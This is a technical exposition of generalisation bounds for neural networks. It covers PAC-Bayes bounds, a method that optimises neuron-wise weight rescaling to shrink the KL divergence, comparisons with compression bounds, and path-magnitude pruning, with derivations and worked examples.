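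This is a real improvement, but the guarantee is modest because guessing between two classes gives an error of 1/2, so a bound between 1/2 and 1 is worse than guessing. Training stopped as soon as the training error fell below 10%, and the learning rate was only 0.001. Both choices help keep the weights near their initial values. The experiments varied the width but not the number of training images, so they do not test whether κ grows with n, as the distance from initialisation did in Nagarajan and Kolter's deeper networks.

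The scale of the initial weights makes the result hard to extend to deep networks. With one hidden layer, only the output weights multiply a change in the incoming weights, and the inputs to the hidden units stay fixed during training. In a deeper network, a change in the first layer passes through every later layer and is multiplied along each path by the full weights of those layers, including their initial values. Under the usual random initialisation, the absolute weights into a unit with 1,024 inputs sum to about 36, so each additional hidden layer of that width would multiply the term by roughly 36. The inputs to the upper layers also change as the lower layers train, which the proof for one hidden layer does not cover. Magen and Shamir's example of a class centred on a nonzero matrix also suggests that a deep version would have to use more of the network's structure than the distance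 each layer has moved.

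## Choosing the best rescaling in a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to networks with random weights, whereas a uniform bound has to hold for the worst network in a class. The PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far the distribution of those weights is from one fixed before anyone saw the data. Such bounds have given some of the tightest guarantees for deep networks, but in their usual form they change when the weights are rescaled. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) showed in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* how to find the rescaling that makes the bound smallest.

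### From counting classifiers to comparing distributions

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts with a choice among M classifiers listed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every classifier on the list is at most √(log(M/δ)/(2n)). For M = 100 classifiers, n = 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.062, so a classifier with a training error of 0.26 has an expected error of at most 0.322. The bound includes log M because the data are used to choose among the classifiers. A network with continuous weights has infinitely many possible settings, so this formula gives no bound for it.

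PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with a comparison of two distributions over the weights. The prior P must be fixed before anyone sees the data. The posterior Q may depend on the data in any way, and is often a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(Q‖P) = average, over weights w drawn from Q, of log(q(w)/p(w))

where q and p are the two densities. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is log M, as before. If P is continuous and Q always returns exactly the trained weights, the divergence is infinite, which is why the bound needs some randomness around them.

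For a single weight with a standard normal prior and a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation r,

KL = ½(μ² + r² − log r² − 1)

and for independent weights the divergences add up. (For a prior with mean zero and another standard deviation, one measures μ and r in units of it.) Large weights are expensive because of μ², and precise weights are expensive because of −log r². A network that still works when its weights are blurred can use a larger r, which is how flat minima enter these bounds.

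For a loss between 0 and C and any t > 0 chosen in advance, the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average expected error ≤ average training error + tC²/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q, so the guarantee applies to random networks near the trained one, not to the trained network itself.

The proof has the same ingredients as peeling inside an exponential. For fixed weights, Hoeffding's inequality shows that exp(t · gap), averaged over training sets, is at most exp(t²C²/(8n)). This remains true if we also average over weights drawn from P, because P does not depend on the training set. To get from P to Q, we write the average under P as an average under Q of exp(t · gap − log(q/p)) and apply Jensen's inequality, which gives

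t · (average gap under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(average of exp(t · gap) under P)

The last term does not involve Q. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds t²C²/(8n) + log(1/δ) with probability at most δ, and dividing by t completes the proof.

Rouchouse and colleagues print t²C/(8n) instead of tC²/(8n), which must be a slip, since dividing t²C²/(8n) by t leaves a single t. They call the result a McAllester-type bound, after David McAllester, while Alquier credits the form with t to Olivier Catoni. With the best t, the terms after the training error add up to

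C · √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

McAllester's theorem has a similar square root, with slightly larger constants and no t. One can choose t after seeing the data by dividing δ among a list of candidate values. A list of 100 values adds only log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the divergence.

### One unit, two weights

Take the network w₂ · σ(w₁x), with a standard normal prior on each weight. Suppose both trained weights are 1, and the posterior for each is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each weight contributes ½(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = ½ to the KL divergence between posterior and prior, so the total is 1.

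Now multiply every draw of w₁ by c and divide the corresponding w₂ by c. The random networks compute exactly the same functions with the same probabilities. But w₁ now has mean and standard deviation c, and w₂ has mean and standard deviation 1/c. The logarithms cancel, and the divergence becomes

c² + 1/c² − 1

At c = 10, the KL divergence is about 99. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap rises from 0.045 at c = 1 to 0.23, although neither the training error nor the expected error changes.

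An earlier remedy was to rescale the prior as well. Applying the same invertible map to both distributions leaves their divergence unchanged, because the two densities change by the same factor. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) used this to derive a scale-invariant bound, under an assumption that ties the prior to the scaling of the network. The bound is the same for all rescaled versions of the network, but this approach did not involve searching for a rescaling that gives a smaller bound.

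### Four divergences

The ideal bound would use the divergence between the distributions of the functions that the networks compute, but nobody can calculate it. Rouchouse and colleagues consider four divergences, any of which gives a valid bound. In the table, each divergence is at most as large as the one below it.

| What the divergence compares | Can one compute it? |
|---|---|
| Path products and signs of the weights | No |
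| Weights after the best random rescaling | No |
| Weights after the best fixed rescaling | Yes, for common priors |
| Weights as trained | Yes, for common priors |

A fixed rescaling uses the same factors for every draw of the weights, while the factors in a random rescaling may vary between draws and depend on the weights drawn. Fixed factors are a special case of random ones, and leaving the weights unchanged is a special case of fixed factors, which explains the order of the lower three rows.

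The top row follows from the data-processing inequality: discarding information cannot increase a divergence. For example, a network might have four possible weight settings, A, A′, B and B′, where A and A′ compute one function and B and B′ another. The prior gives each setting a probability of 1/4, and the posterior puts all its probability on A. The divergence between the distributions over settings is log 4, or 1.39. If we record only the function, the prior gives the one computed by A a probability of 1/2, and the divergence falls to log 2, or 0.69. The divergence over settings would also be log 2 if the posterior split its probability evenly between A and A′.

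In general, the divergence between the weights equals the divergence between what we record plus the average divergence within the groups of settings we no longer distinguish. The second part is never negative. In the one-unit network, rescaling by 10 adds 98 to it and nothing to the first part.

Path products and signs are a suitable record of the weights because they determine the network's function and don't change under rescaling. The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound also works with this record in place of the weights, since it uses the weights only through the generalisation gap, which depends only on the function.

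The divergence in the top row is intractable even for normal distributions. A product of independent normal variables is not normal. For two variables, its density involves a Bessel function, and the divergence between two such products rarely has a closed formula. Different paths also share weights, so their products are dependent and the total divergence is not a sum over paths. For random rescaling, one would also have to search over every way the factors could depend on the weights.

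Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether the best random rescaling always reaches the top row. It does in the one-unit network. If we rescale each draw so that both weights have the same absolute value, the product and the signs determine the rescaled weights and vice versa, so the two divergences are equal.

### Why one may choose the factors after training

One can choose the scale of the weights after seeing the result without invalidating the bound, because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once and a rescaled posterior is another posterior. For the same reason, δ needs no correction, however many rescalings one tries. The rescaled networks compute the same functions as the originals, so both average errors stay the same and only the divergence changes.

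In general, the prior cannot be rescaled after seeing the data. Rouchouse and colleagues define the middle two divergences in the table by rescaling both distributions, but for fixed factors, rescaling only the posterior can give the same divergence. For example, suppose a unit's incoming weights are multiplied by 6 under the posterior and by 2 under the prior. Undoing the factor of 2 in both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged and gives the original prior and a posterior rescaled by 3.

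### Finding the factors one unit at a time

For a standard normal prior, the best factor for a single unit has a simple formula if all the other factors are held fixed. Let I be the sum of the average squares of the unit's incoming weights under the posterior, including its bias, and let O be the same sum for its outgoing weights. Let k be the number of incoming weights minus the number of outgoing ones. Rescaling the unit by c changes the divergence to

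½(I · c² + O/c²) − k · log c + terms that do not depend on c

Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation for c², whose positive solution is

c² = (k + √(k² + 4 · I · O))/(2I)

If the unit has equally many incoming and outgoing weights, then k = 0 and c = (O/I)^(1/4), which makes the two sums equal. Weight decay produces the same balance, except that its sums leave out the posterior's spread. In the one-unit network rescaled by 10, I is 100 + 100 = 200 and O is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The formula gives c = 0.1, which restores the original weights and returns the divergence to 1.

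Rescaling one unit changes the sums for its neighbours, so the algorithm goes through the hidden units repeatedly. It can update units at the same time if they are not connected to each other, so in a layered network it can update all the odd layers together and then all the even ones.

Such a procedure could in principle stop at a poor solution, because the divergence is not a convex function of the factors. It becomes convex if we write each factor as c_v = exp(z_v). The weight from unit u to unit v then contributes

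½ · (average square of the weight) · exp(2(z_v − z_u)) − (z_v − z_u)

which is an exponential plus a straight line. The sum over all weights is strictly convex and grows without limit in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the updates converge to it from any starting point. The proof covers any normal prior with mean zero and independent weights, and any posterior with a density and finite average squares.

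### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rouchouse and colleagues tried the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on 55,000 images. Their test accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 98.1%. They also used a CIFAR-10 network with nine convolutional layers, about 5.2 million parameters and a test accuracy of 86%. For this network they drew the prior's standard deviation at random from 0.01 to 1 and the posterior's from 0.0001 to 0.05, and computed the bound for each pair.

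The best fixed rescaling typically made the divergence about four times smaller, which roughly halved the bound because the bound on the gap grows with the square root of the divergence. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1. The computation is fast enough that the MNIST runs took 33 minutes in total on a laptop.

Much of the gain on MNIST probably comes from the spread of the weights. The prior had a standard deviation of 1 for every weight and the posterior had 0.03, so each weight adds at least ½(0.0009 + 7.01 − 1), or about 3, to the KL divergence. For 25,000 weights the total is 75,000, which makes the bound √(75,000/110,000) = 0.83 before counting the means. For 1.5 million weights, the same calculation gives 6.4.

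Suppose a hidden unit has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. If all the means were zero, these weights would contribute about 2,390 to the KL divergence before rescaling. The best factor is 33, which widens the spread of the incoming weights to almost exactly that of the prior, so their contribution falls to nearly zero. The spread of the outgoing weights narrows, and they contribute 65. In a trained network the means are not zero, and multiplying the incoming ones by 33 would add a lot to the KL divergence, so the real reduction is smaller. A unit between two layers of equal width has as many incoming as outgoing weights, so k = 0 and rescaling cannot reduce its KL divergence in this way.

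A prior with a smaller standard deviation for the first layer would achieve part of the same reduction without rescaling. One can choose such a prior before training, for instance from the number of inputs to each unit. The experiments don't include this comparison, so they don't show how much neuron-wise rescaling adds to a well-chosen prior. The CIFAR-10 results cover many standard deviations, which is some evidence that the gain isn't only due to a poor prior, but each prior uses the same standard deviation for all layers.

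The guarantees are also still weak. Halving a bound that starts above 1 leaves it above 0.5, whereas the MNIST networks misclassify 2% to 4% of test images.

### Smaller bounds by other routes

Compression gives far smaller PAC-Bayes bounds. A prior can give each network a probability that falls with the length of its shortest description, so a network with a short description has a small divergence. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues restricted training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounded the coordinates. Their bounds on the error were 11.6% for MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network needed about 0.4 kilobytes, which corresponds to a divergence of roughly 2,200, compared with the 75,000 above. With a prior that depended on part of the data, the bounds fell to 1.4% and 16.6%.

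Researchers have since extended this approach to language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to a pretrained model, since the pretrained model is already known. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a Catoni-style bound to models that grade other models' answers. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a surrogate model and does not restrict the architecture or the activation function, whereas rescaling requires positive homogeneity.

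A held-out test set is still better than a bound for estimating the error of a particular network. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds on the expected error of neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from splitting the data into training and test sets.

### Bounding the effect of a change in the weights

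Some PAC-Bayes bounds replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. These bounds also require a limit on how fast the generalisation gap can change with the weights. In terms of the weights themselves, the usual limit is a product of spectral norms, which can grow exponentially with depth.

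The inequality of Gonon and colleagues described earlier bounds the change in the output by the total change in the path products, and rescaling does not change this bound. If an input has coordinates outside [−1, 1], the bound is the total multiplied by the largest |xᵢ|. For every architecture, there are weights and an input for which the change in the output equals the bound, so the constant cannot be smaller.

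The proof resembles the one for a change in the input, but here the weights change gradually from one set to the other. Units may switch on or off at only finitely many points along the way, and no path product may reverse direction, because reversals would make the total change too large. If no weight is zero, changing each weight at a constant percentage rate satisfies both conditions, because each path product then also changes at a constant percentage rate.

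Using this in a Wasserstein bound is harder than using path products with the KL divergence, because the inequality covers only weights with the same signs and the distance can grow when path products and signs replace the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues compare one-unit networks with weights (3, 3) and (0, 0). The absolute differences between the weights sum to 6, but those between the path products and signs sum to 11, with 9 from the product and 1 from each sign.

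The inequality is already useful for pruning. For inputs between −1 and 1, removing a weight changes the output by at most the absolute product of the weights along each path, summed over all paths through the removed weight. Gonon and colleagues call this sum the weight's path-magnitude. It equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to that weight, so one forward and one backward pass give the path-magnitudes of all the weights. This takes 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18.

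In the earlier example

f(x) = 2σ(3x₁ − x₂) − 5σ(2x₂)

the non-zero weight with the smallest absolute value is −1, and its path-magnitude of 2 is also the smallest. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 turns them into 30 and −10 and reduces its output weight to 0.2. Pruning by absolute value would now remove the 0.2, which disconnects the whole unit and changes the output at (1, −1) from 8 to 0. The path-magnitudes are still 2 for the weight that is now −10 and 8 for the output weight, so path-magnitude pruning makes the same choice as before.

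Gonon and colleagues tested path-magnitude pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They pruned the trained network, reset the remaining weights to their values from an early epoch and trained again. For pruning rates between 10% and 80%, the final accuracy matched that of pruning by absolute value. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, pruning by absolute value removed different weights and the accuracy dropped sharply, while path-magnitude pruning was unaffected.

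### Path products after the path norm

*What Survives of Path Norms?*, a 2026 perspective paper, concludes that the path norm did not fully meet expectations as a bound in its own right, because its values are often several orders of magnitude too large. The value of 10²⁹ for ResNet-18 supports this. The paper argues that the lasting contribution is the representation behind the norm, which consists of the path products and a record of which paths are active. Besides pruning and PAC-Bayes bounds, it lists work on when a network's function determines its weights, on optimisers that respect the rescaling symmetry, and on quantities that stay constant during idealised gradient descent.

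*Path-conditioned training* illustrates why the representation can be useful even where its norm is not. Rescaling leaves the path products unchanged but changes their derivatives with respect to the weights. In the one-unit network, the product w₁w₂ has derivatives w₂ and w₁, which become w₂/c and c · w₁ after rescaling. These derivatives determine how a gradient step changes the function, so one can choose c to improve training without changing the initial function.

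In theory, using path products instead of weights could make the divergence smaller than any fixed rescaling does, but all the bounds in the PAC-Bayes experiments so far come from rescaled weights. Nobody yet knows how much smaller the bounds would be with path products. Rouchouse and colleagues suggest looking for priors defined directly on the path representation, for which one could compute the divergence.
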